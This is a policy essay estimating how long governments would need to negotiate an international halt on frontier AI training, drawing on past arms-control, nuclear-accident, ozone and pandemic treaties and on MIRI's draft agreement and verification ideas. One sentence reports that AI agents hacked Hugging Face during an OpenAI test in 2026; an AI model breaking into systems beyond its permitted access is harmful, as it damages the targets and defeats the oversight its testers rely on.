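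Suppose two governments are deadlocked over two versions of a treaty. Each would gain $1 billion a year more from its preferred version than from the other, and each loses $5 billion for every year without a treaty. If the treaty will last two years, the better terms are worth at most $2 billion, and a government would lose that much by waiting less than five months. If the treaty is permanent and governments discount the future by 10 percent a year, the better terms are worth $10 billion, so a government could hold out for almost two years and still come out ahead if the other side then gave in.

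Neither government knows when the other will give in. Fearon modelled the standoff as a war of attrition, a game in which both sides pay for every day of delay and the first to quit concedes the prize. If the game doesn't end at once, the average delay in years is:

**Expected delay = (x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])**

In this model, a treaty produces a benefit of 1 each year for the two governments to share. The first government would receive *x* under its preferred version and *y* under the other, so *x* − *y* is the amount in dispute. Each year without a treaty, the governments lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ respectively, and *r* is the annual discount rate. The first row below is Fearon's example, and each of the other rows changes one number from it.

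| Situation | Amount in dispute | Yearly loss without a treaty, each side | Discount rate | Average delay | Chance of a deal within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon's example | 1 | 5 | 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| Governments care more about the future | 1 | 5 | 5% | 2 years | 39% |
| Going without a treaty hurts twice as much | 1 | 10 | 10% | 6 months | 86% |
| The two versions are closer together | 0.5 | 5 | 10% | Just under 6 months | 88% |

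These are the longest delays the model allows, since it also has outcomes in which one side may concede immediately.

The third row describes what a crisis might do. If a shock makes governments feel that every month without a treaty harms them, they should settle sooner, and if the alarm fades, waiting becomes easier again. But both sides have to feel the harm. In a version of the model where neither side knows how much delay hurts the other, the government that suffers less holds out longer and tends to get its way.

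The main weakness of this simple model is that it allows only two possible treaties, while real negotiators can compromise between them. Fearon acknowledges that in models that allow compromise, negotiators sometimes agree immediately and sometimes still stall, depending on what each side knows about the other. He also lists technical complexity and the time leaders need to win support at home among the reasons for delay.

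The theory does help explain which deadlines work. In 1967 governments made the decisive concessions in a round of trade talks only when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire. Deadlines that trade negotiators set for themselves were mostly useless, because everyone knew they could extend them. WHO's members extended their own deadline for the Pandemic Agreement, whereas the INF negotiators worked towards a summit that both leaders had publicly committed to attend. But WHO's members met the deadline they had set themselves for amending their health regulations, so a deadline that negotiators can extend may be enough when the remaining disputes are small.

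### When every government must agree

Adding governments makes holding out more dangerous if each of them can block the result. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models why this causes delay. In each round, governments can publicly vow to reject any offer below some minimum. A vow may then fail, for instance because new evidence gives the government an excuse to drop it. A randomly chosen government then proposes how to divide the benefits, and the others vote.

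In a simple example, three governments are dividing a benefit worth 100, and each has vowed to refuse anything less than 60. Each vow has an even chance of surviving the round. The government making the proposal is not bound by its own vow, but it must satisfy the other two. One time in four, both of their vows survive, and the round ends without a deal because the proposal would have to give them 120. Governments accept this risk because a vow benefits the government that made it whenever the other vow fails.

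If any two of the three can adopt a deal instead, the government making the proposal needs only one partner and will choose the one that demands less. A government that demands a lot is likely to be left out with nothing, so each has a reason to ask for less. Miettinen and Vanberg show that this competition removes the delay completely, even in a large group where all but one must agree. Under unanimity, delay gets worse as the group grows.

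Talks can fail even when nearly everyone supports the compromise. The World Trade Organization missed a December 2002 deadline for a decision on access to medicines because a single member prevented consensus. According to an article on LSE Blogs, the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009 ended without agreement even though all the major powers backed the final package, and governments succeeded in Cancún a year later although their interests had hardly changed. The article attributes the failure at Copenhagen partly to how the hosts managed the talks.

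Evidence from the European Union supports the prediction about voting rules. Häge reports in *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* that studies of EU lawmaking disagree about much else but consistently find that ministers decide faster when a qualified majority can adopt a law. Ministers rarely need to outvote anyone under this rule. In Häge's own simulation, governments compromise because they fear being isolated as others approach a majority. The simulated talks take longer when there are more negotiators or when the negotiators are more patient.

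A majority of states can adopt a treaty's text but, unlike a majority passing an EU law, usually cannot bind the states it outvotes, since they can decline to join. The Montreal Protocol is an exception because its parties agreed in advance to let a majority tighten existing limits for all of them. Without such an agreement, majority voting saves time only if the treaty would be useful without the objectors, which is not true of the Pandemic Agreement's annex.

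### The four cases compared

These findings suggest several reasons why some governments agreed quickly after a crisis and others did not. The table lists the four main cases, using the dates of the convention on early notification for the 1986 accident conventions.

| | Test ban | Accident conventions | Montreal Protocol | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock to mandate | 225 days | 25 days | Mandate came 55 days before the shock | 671 days |
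| Mandate to agreed text | 45 days | 128 days | 908 days, including 289 of formal talks | 1,266 days, without the annex |
| Agreed text to entry into force | 77 days | 31 days | 473 days | Not yet open for signature |
| States negotiating | 3 | 62 | 25 at the first session | More than 190 entitled to take part |
| Prepared text | Complete draft | Detailed guidelines | Framework convention and unfinished protocol | None |
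| Main duty | Stop tests in three environments | Warn other states | Cut CFCs by half | Prevent outbreaks and share vaccines |
| Inspection inside states | None | None | None | None |
| Who bears the costs | Each nuclear power, in much the same way | The state where an accident happens | CFC producers and users | Vaccine makers, and states that supply pathogens |

The number of states is the easiest explanation to check. Three governments negotiated the test ban in 45 days. If the effect that Moser and Rose found in trade negotiations also applied here, 62 governments would take about seven times as long, or roughly ten months. But the 62 governments that negotiated the accident conventions took 128 days, and their experts spent much of that time waiting for meetings to open. Those governments also finished sooner than the smaller group that began the ozone talks. The number of states may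 have slowed the Pandemic Agreement, but the same membership amended the health regulations in two years.

None of the four treaties has an end date, so end dates cannot explain why some were negotiated faster than others. All four let a state withdraw, which reduces the risk of being stuck with bad terms. The dispute over the test ban's withdrawal clause shows that negotiators cared about this.

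Inspection cannot explain the differences either, since none of the four treaties provides for it. But its absence from all four is informative. Fearon argues that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement's terms if they expect to be unable to enforce it. They may instead discuss how to monitor one, sign something vague or not negotiate at all. Anyone who studies only serious negotiations will therefore find few that broke down over cheating, and may wrongly conclude that inspection is a minor obstacle. Fearon's example is the test ban, where serious talks succeeded on the part of the problem that each side could monitor from outside.

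Less demanding treaties have moved faster in some cases but not others. The lightest duties entered into force fastest. But governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required companies to halve production of valuable chemicals, faster than on the Pandemic Agreement, which asks manufacturers to reserve a fifth of their output in rare emergencies.

The way a treaty divides burdens and benefits fits the differences in speed better. The three nuclear powers all gave up the same kind of test. In 1986, any country with reactors might one day have to give a warning or need one, so governments had little reason to fight over whom the duty to warn favoured. The ozone negotiators fought over rival plans that suited their own industries, but producers could expect to sell substitutes, and their competitors would face the same limits. In the pandemic talks, some countries mainly supply viruses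 and others mainly make vaccines. A small change in the wording moves benefits from one group to the other for decades, so the amount in dispute in Fearon's formula is large.

Four cases cannot prove this, and hindsight can affect judgments about who bears a burden. But the division of burdens also fits evidence from outside the table. The United States and the Soviet Union would have had equal rights to inspect, but they were so far apart in 1963 because the Soviet government had more to hide.

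### Whether the prepared text made the difference

Governments in the table seem to have negotiated faster when they had text prepared. Those with a complete draft took 45 days from mandate to text, those with guidelines 128, those with an unfinished protocol 908, and those with nothing 1,266. If the prepared text caused the faster negotiations, diplomats could save years by drafting treaties before they need them.

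States have also negotiated quickly without a prepared text. The INF negotiators wrote the most complex inspection rules of their time in about nine months, with little earlier work on verification to guide them. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline 76 days after Moscow accepted the idea, without a model treaty. Both agreements involved only two governments whose leaders wanted a result. No large group of states in the table finished quickly without a prepared text, so preparation may matter more when many governments have to agree on the same wording.

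Having a draft text was not enough to secure agreement either. The comprehensive test ban draft of 1962 was the better prepared of the two Western drafts, but it failed. The negotiators of the pathogen annex had draft contracts and two full models by July 2026 and still could not agree.

Third, governments may write good drafts on subjects where they already mostly agree. If so, the ease of the subject would explain both the good draft and the quick treaty. Lechner and Wüthrich similarly found that governments were more likely to open trade talks with partners whose earlier agreements contained the same provisions as their own. The limited test ban is an example, because Goodby did not expect a complete ban to succeed and planned the limited one as an alternative.

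Selection of this kind does not explain everything, because governments also draft treaties on hard subjects. They worked for years on a complete test ban and on chemical weapons while they still disagreed about inspection. But the drafts of the comprehensive test ban and the ozone protocol had gaps where governments disagreed most. When a draft has no such gaps, governments have usually either finished bargaining or left out what they could not settle.

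A prepared text might save a large group of states several months to a year of drafting, but not most of the bargaining that follows. WHO's negotiators took a year longer than the IAEA's staff to produce a full draft. The IAEA's staff had guidelines to work from, but some of the difference reflects the Pandemic Agreement's much wider scope.

Preparation can still shorten the bargaining indirectly. Experts who meet for years learn which demands the other side will never accept, and a shared scientific assessment can remove an excuse for delay, as the ozone modellers' meeting in Würzburg did. But these gains come from the meetings and assessments, not from having a draft. If outside experts wrote a text alone, governments could use its language but would still have to find out which terms the others would accept.

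### Crises that produced no treaty

All four main cases reached at least an adopted text, so they make crises look more likely to produce treaties than they are. Three other cases ended with no treaty or with a weaker instrument.

| Shock | Text available to negotiators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | American plan, written in early 1946 | No treaty |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | Existing safety convention and a proposed amendment | Non-binding declaration after 3 years 11 months |
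| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Existing international bank rules | New non-binding rules after 2 years 3 months |

Governments reached a mandate for negotiating controls on atomic energy sooner than they did for the test ban. The UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose controls on 24 January 1946, 171 days after Hiroshima. By March an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had written a detailed plan, and in June Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the commission. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No state would be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

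Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then discuss controls. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and forgo a bomb while the United States still had some. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether others were building weapons. On 30 December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No treaty followed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

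Few shocks have been larger, and the Americans wrote a serious plan in only a few months. But a quick mandate and a good text could not settle which side would give up an advantage first.

After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed adding a short passage to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, so governments did not need to negotiate a new treaty. The passage would have required new reactors to limit long-term contamination of surrounding land in an accident, and operators to use the same aim to identify improvements to existing plants. The United States, Russia and others opposed the amendment. They argued that ratification would take years and leave the convention's members with different duties. Improving old plants would also have been expensive. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted a declaration with much the same principles but no legal force.

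In 1986, governments had turned advisory guidelines into binding duties. After Fukushima they did the reverse, turning Switzerland's proposed binding amendment into an advisory text. The 1986 duties concerned warnings to other countries, while the Swiss amendment concerned how each country built and ran its own reactors.

The bank rules had a better outcome. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and financial regulators set common standards, already had rules, known as Basel II, when Lehman Brothers failed. It published their replacement, Basel III, 822 days later, about as long as the ozone negotiators took to get from the *Nature* paper to an agreed text. Basel III raised the minimum share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that it must fund with shareholders' money from 2 percent to 4.5 percent, and added a further buffer of 2.5 percent.

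The committee cannot make law, so each government had to adopt the standards at home. Banks had until 2019 to meet them in full, and regulators did not finish a second package until December 2017. Even so, the rules imposed significant costs on a powerful industry. A non-binding agreement can be strict when the officials who negotiate it also supervise the companies it affects. Such an agreement would be harder to arrange between military rivals, who could not count on each other's regulators to enforce it.

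The failed negotiations show that having a draft ready when a shock occurs is not enough reason to predict a treaty. Negotiators had both a shock and a usable text for the limited test ban, the accident conventions and the Montreal Protocol, all of which succeeded. They also had both for the comprehensive test ban, the atomic plan and the Fukushima amendment, none of which became binding. Three successes in six attempts is not a meaningful success rate, because the cases are not a random sample.

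The shock of Chernobyl did matter for the accident conventions. Governments had settled for guidelines after Three Mile Island, but after Chernobyl they wrote modest duties that they already understood into law. The failed negotiations include no case in which a shock made duties binding despite strong opposition from a powerful state.

### Crises as brief openings

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why crises lead to new policies. It argues that change in American government becomes possible when, at the same time, officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the politics are favourable. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, so people who want change keep proposals ready and wait for a problem to attach them to.

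Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to international rules on AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They argue that the United States and China have too little reason to accept binding limits now, but that a crisis could speed up decisions and "weaken vetoes". They recommend preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty texts, along with technical institutions, shutdown tools and diplomatic channels that governments could use at once. They do not claim that crises reliably lead to good rules, and they see the response to COVID-19 partly as a warning.

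Much of the record supports Wilkinson and colleagues' advice about institutions. The IAEA could host negotiations within weeks of Chernobyl, and the OPCW could send trained inspectors to Syria. The record gives less support to their claim about vetoes. Three and a half months after Chernobyl, the United States could still exclude nuclear weapons from the duty to report accidents. Even after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union did not accept seven inspections a year. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit Chernobyl with producing agreement on nuclear safety norms, but the treaty on reactor safety came eight years later.

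Other researchers question how much a crisis alone can explain. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how the US Congress responded to different disasters. Earthquakes led to more sustained work on policy than hurricanes did, partly because a community of scientists and engineers was already proposing and defending measures against earthquakes.

In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen point out that researchers often identify turning points by looking back from a major change, so every turning point they study led to one. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a crisis can make change more likely without bringing it about, and that near misses deserve as much attention as crises that led to change. The atomic plan and the Fukushima amendment are near misses. A list that began with shocks instead of treaties would probably contain many more,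 including accidents after which no government proposed a treaty.

The ozone negotiations also show that the opportunity for agreement after a crisis can last for years. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely five years after scientists reported the ozone hole. New measurements, the development of substitutes and a fixed date for the next review kept the effort going that long, which public alarm would probably not have done.

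## How long an AI halt would take to negotiate without a prepared text

If a crisis had pushed governments towards an AI halt in late 2026, their negotiators would have started almost from nothing. No government is publicly known to have tabled a draft by 5 December, although a research non-profit has written a full text.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring,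 and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips in one place (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The parties would also ban some research on algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep improving AI without larger training runs.

### Calls for control in the autumn of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. World leaders took up the subject when the UN General Assembly opened in September, and 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed a joint statement on 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members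 to "explore creating an international institution" that could help verify standards and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They do not ask anyone to stop training, and neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed.

The next day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The institute's own demands included a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, but Aguirre addressed them to each country separately.

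On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The three asked for cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The same day, American lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Such a law could restrain American companies before a treaty was agreed, but it could not restrain their Chinese competitors.

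The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, have agreed on less. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that a September summit in Washington produced a communication channel for AI incidents and a plan for talks on AI in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary said after Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted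 that neither side had explained how this would work. The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline, which was also easier to agree on than a limit on weapons.

Other governments are working on safety standards and on particular uses of AI:

- On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe and widely available.
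- Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office, No 10's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).
- Ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons to begin in November, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

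None of these is a mandate to negotiate an AI halt. The British plan comes closest to a timetable for general AI rules, but its four aims would let developers continue training if they kept control and disclosed the risks.

### A draft with no government behind it

The MIRI text has less diplomatic weight than the limited test ban draft had in 1962. When the United States and Britain presented that draft in Geneva, they were telling the Soviet Union what they would sign, and Soviet delegates had to respond. MIRI is an institute, so its draft doesn't commit any government to anything. It also doesn't show which terms the American and Chinese militaries, or the companies that own the chips, would refuse.

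An institute can also change its terms easily. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) outlined a version with 16 articles and suggested that monitoring begin at about eight top-end chips. By November the threshold was more than 16 chips. Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained for months without settling a difference of similar size, between three and seven inspections a year.

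Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and offer the text as a goal for research and policy. It could still save governments some work by giving them definitions to argue over and showing where the technical difficulties are. But officials would have to turn it into a national position before they could propose anything, and neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly begun that work.

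### Guest's forecast of four years

In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, forecast how long it would take the United States, China and possibly others to sign an agreement regulating large training runs, with verification. Guest counted from the point when alarm about extreme risks from AI had spread widely enough among officials and the public to make drastic measures possible. Guest expected signing the agreement to take about four years from then, with a 90 percent chance that it would take between two and eight.

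This estimate applies only if the two countries negotiate seriously and would eventually succeed. Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40 percent, even after widespread alarm in both countries and a strong campaign for an agreement. That figure is the product of a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted and a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would follow.

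For the time needed, Guest began with five reference classes and gave each a weight.

| Reference class | Weight | Average time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years | 1.88 |
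| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | 100% | | 4.5 years |

Guest then lowered the average to four years, mainly because officials who feared a catastrophe would work faster than the negotiators in these classes had. The delay between alarm and the opening of talks would probably add only a few months. But Guest also thought governments might deliberately negotiate slowly while they learned which safety measures worked best.

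The safeguards class distorts the result. It covers the agreements that let the IAEA inspect nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons. Guest timed these from when a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to when its safeguards took effect, so the 9.4 years include ratification and any period when nobody was negotiating. Guest timed the other classes only to signature. Without the safeguards class, the contributions add up to 2.66, and dividing by the remaining weight of 0.8 gives about 3.3 years. A proportional cut for urgency would reduce that to a little under three years.

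Both multilateral classes come from Simonelli's dataset, and one is a subset of the other, so half the total weight depends on a single source. Guest acknowledged that overlap between the classes makes the spread of outcomes look narrower than it is. All five classes contain only agreements that governments concluded, so the four-year estimate leaves out the risk that negotiations fail.

The lower end of the range may also be too confident. Guest pictured a roughly lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow outcomes. If 5 percent of cases take less than two years and 5 percent take more than eight, such a distribution gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a signature within a year. That seems too low for two governments in a hurry. The INF negotiators wrote the treaty's inspection rules in nine months, although the Soviet Union had already accepted inspection in principle.

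Guest may have been too optimistic about what happens after signature. He gave a 70 percent chance that within six months the agreement would be in force or governments would mostly be following it, but he had not looked at how long verification usually takes to set up. The first INF inspections came almost seven months after the treaty was signed, even though the American inspectors could draw on an army for staff and aircraft.

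Another reason for caution about all these comparisons, according to Scher, is that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI and expect large profits from it. Scher put the market for CFCs at the time of the Montreal Protocol at around $10 billion and compared it with the $4 trillion stock market value of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. Sales and share values are different things, but an AI halt would clearly threaten far more wealth than the ozone treaty did.

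### What negotiators would have to write

The central clauses of an AI halt would cover four subjects, and governments could disagree about each of them.

| Subject | Scher and colleagues' answer | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Activity halted | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research that leads towards superintelligence | How high to set the limit, and which research to ban |
| Parties | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Who governs the agreement, and what other states get for joining |
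| Verification | Chip tracking, monitored data centres and challenge inspections | What inspectors may see of commercial and military computing |
| Duration and exit | Until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly decades | Who decides that it is safe, and when a state may leave |

The limit on training would be especially hard to set. In 2025 the proposed threshold was already below the computing power used to train two models that anyone could download, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They also point out that better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. A limit that was cautious when they wrote it could therefore be too loose by the time governments adopted it. The drafters of the 1963 test ban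 did not have this problem, because a nuclear explosion remained the same kind of event while they negotiated.

The length of a halt could be simpler to negotiate if governments accepted a fixed period. Under one proposal, a new organisation would spend that period working out the conditions for resuming development, and states could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances. A short first term might also speed up negotiations, since governments tend to settle faster when an agreement has an end date.

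### Four estimates from past cases

An AI halt could take several forms, from separate declarations to a treaty open to every country. The table adds up how long each stage took in the closest historical cases. The totals are rough estimates that no source has published, and the lower ones assume that every stage goes as fast as it did in its quickest precedent.

| Stage, in days | Parallel declarations | Light treaty | Inspected agreement between the US and China | Near-universal treaty |
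|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock to mandate, or to the first offer | 25–225 | 25–225 | 25–225 | 25–671 |
| Mandate to agreed text | No text | 76–493 | 271 | 1,266–1,996 |
| Agreed text, or offer, to taking effect | 70 | 31–77 | 176 | 473–639 |
| Taking effect to working verification | No verification | 0 | 30 | 0, if there are no inspectors |
| Total | 95–295 | 132–795 | 502–702 | 1,764–3,306 |
| Approximate length | 3 to 10 months | 4 months to 2 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months to 1 year 11 months | 4 years 10 months to 9 years |

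**Parallel declarations.** The first stage took 25 days after Chernobyl and 225 days after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1958, 70 days passed between Eisenhower's offer of a moratorium on nuclear tests and its start date. Two leaders who each declared a halt could move faster, since neither would need the other's signature. The arrangement would break down if one country secretly prepared a large training run, or if the two disagreed about what they had promised to stop. A developer in another country could also carry on, as France did with nuclear tests.

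A **light treaty** might require governments to report large training runs and serious accidents, or ban something that outsiders can see. The shortest estimate for the text stage is 76 days, based on the hotline agreement. The longest is the 128 days of the accident conventions plus the extra year that WHO's negotiators needed for drafting. The estimate of the time to entry into force is based on the notification convention and the test ban.

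The closest equivalent of the 1963 ban might be a ban on building more large data centres. Scher notes that one top-end chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a centre with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town. Outsiders could detect that power use without sending inspectors. But they could not tell what the chips were computing, and developers could keep training in existing centres, much as the superpowers kept testing underground. Governments could try to close that gap by limiting training itself, but the treaty would then probably need inspectors.

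**An inspected agreement between the United States and China.** The figures for the steps after the mandate come from the INF Treaty, which took 271 days from the first detailed American proposal for inspections to the signing, another 176 days to enter into force and another 30 until the first visit by inspectors. The total assumes that both governments have already accepted foreign inspectors. The Soviet Union took 3 years 4 months to accept them in the chemical weapons talks and 4 years 10 months in the INF talks. If China or the United States took as long, the total would rise to between 4 years 8 months and 6 years 9 months.

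Neither China nor the United States seems close to accepting inspectors. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot agree to let outsiders examine confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. They add that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. A severe accident might change either government's position, but past crises give little reason to expect that.

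The inspectors' methods are also less mature than those for missiles. Scher describes three ways to check what chips are doing:

- build chips that securely report their own work
- restrict the data links between groups of chips, so that they cannot efficiently train a large model together
- repeat a sample of the declared computing and see whether the results match

All three are at an early stage of research, and Scher calls verification of a research ban one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors with constant access to a data centre could probably start with cruder checks, but expecting verification to work within 30 days of entry into force would be optimistic. Large centres are easy to find, but small ones may be hard to locate.

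The lower total for a near-universal treaty adds together the short time it took to agree on a mandate after Chernobyl, the 1,266 days WHO's members took to adopt the Pandemic Agreement without its annex, and the 473 days the Montreal Protocol took to enter into force. The upper total assumes that WHO's members finish the annex in May 2027 and that ratification then takes 21 months, as it did for the tobacco convention. Neither total allows for inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has them, took about 17 years. Even the upper total could be too low if there is a dispute over what states without leading developers would receive for joining.

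Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China start alone rather than wait for every state. They estimate that without global enforcement, such a deal would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A near-universal treaty would take longer to negotiate, so the two governments would have to persuade or pressure other countries with advanced chips to halt too, well before the treaty was ready. If both governments wanted a rule that bound every state, a Security Council resolution would be faster than a treaty.

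The estimates also suggest that Guest's four-year figure may mislead, because it falls between two different cases. An agreement with inspections could take less than two years if both governments were already willing to admit inspectors, or around five to seven if they were not. A forecaster would learn more from finding out whether Washington and Beijing had accepted inspection than from refining an average of past treaties.

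### How far AI moves during the talks

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that test reasoning. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

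That change took about eight months, and negotiating parallel declarations alone could take that long. An agreement with inspections would take two to three times as long, even if neither side objected to inspectors. One test cannot measure danger, and progress on other tasks may be slower. But if negotiators defined the halt by what the best models could do on the day of the shock, they would probably have to revise the definition before they signed.

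Existing capabilities would also spread while states negotiated. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best model that anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public models that companies keep on their own servers. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity. If the shock is an attack using a newly released model, and the gap stays the same, anyone could download a model with similar abilities within about seven months. An inspected agreement would begin to work at least nine months after that. It could stop developers from training something more dangerous, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

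A short gap between American and Chinese AI companies makes it riskier for one country to stop alone. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. By Raschka's measure it would now be closer to three months, at least for models that companies have released. American leaders would therefore have more reason to insist that China take part before they stopped anything.

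Existing dangerous models would also change what the treaty had to cover. Scher's outline bans large training runs but lets people keep using existing models, on the assumption that none is dangerous. Scher said that if someone had already trained a dangerous model, governments would have to set the limits elsewhere. They might also have to control its use and distribution, which would require more clauses and inspection.

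Governments could limit the damage by pausing development while they negotiated, and Guest thought they might do so to show good faith. An AI halt would then begin within months of a shock, and the agreement with inspections would follow a year or more later. The 1958 moratorium suggests that such a pause would be fragile, but without one, negotiators would be regulating systems that developers had already surpassed.

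### Whether to write the text now

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend off-the-shelf treaty texts because officials in a crisis have no time to negotiate from scratch. Governments would leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who bears the costs, until a crisis makes states ready to agree on them. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, to the Montreal Protocol. The United States had led the drafting of a full amendment years before other governments were ready to adopt it.

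They set three conditions for such a text to work. States must already agree on its core obligations, its language and, in general terms, how to manage compliance. Its parts must be easy to adapt to the particular crisis. And governments must be able to carry it out through existing enforcement mechanisms.

The Kigali Amendment met these conditions more easily than an AI halt could. Its drafters were amending a treaty that had been in use for almost three decades, whereas an AI halt has no existing treaty to amend and no inspectorate. To meet the first condition, states would also have to agree on the core obligations beforehand. They would therefore have to do much of the bargaining before the crisis, and an institute cannot do that for them by drafting a text.

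Some supporters of a treaty argue instead that when governments have to give something up, they usually begin with a shared goal and discover the terms by negotiating. In trade talks, each side knows which industries it wants to protect, but neither knows what the final rules will be. The same would apply to AI, because nobody yet knows what Washington or Beijing would refuse, or what either would accept in exchange for a concession elsewhere. These supporters therefore think that talks shouldn't have to wait for a finished text, and that a detailed plan from outside will have little influence on the result. They still want talks to begin at once, because waiting for an emergency would leave less time to work out the terms.

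States still have to bargain over a treaty's terms when they have a draft, as the blanks in the comprehensive test ban draft showed. A shared goal is not enough to settle the terms either, as the 1946 dispute over whether disarmament or inspection should come first made clear. Preparing a text can at least expose such a dispute before a crisis.

The two positions are compatible if governments prepare the parts that require no concessions. American and Chinese experts could agree on how to count training operations, what qualifies as a top-end chip and how to report an accident. Governments could also run trial inspections at their own data centres, as some did at other sites before the Chemical Weapons Convention. A trial would show officials what an inspector could learn about the models and military work inside, which they need to know before deciding whether to admit inspectors.

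How much time a prepared text would save depends on the kind of agreement. For a light treaty among many states, it could save up to a year, lowering the upper estimate from about 26 months to 14. In the INF talks, 186 days passed between the first detailed American proposal for inspections and the draft inspection protocol. A ready protocol could save the United States and China at most about that long, so their agreement might take 10 months instead of 16. But if either country refused to admit inspectors, the agreement would be delayed for as long as the refusal lasted, even with a finished text. A near-universal treaty might take four to eight years instead of five to nine.
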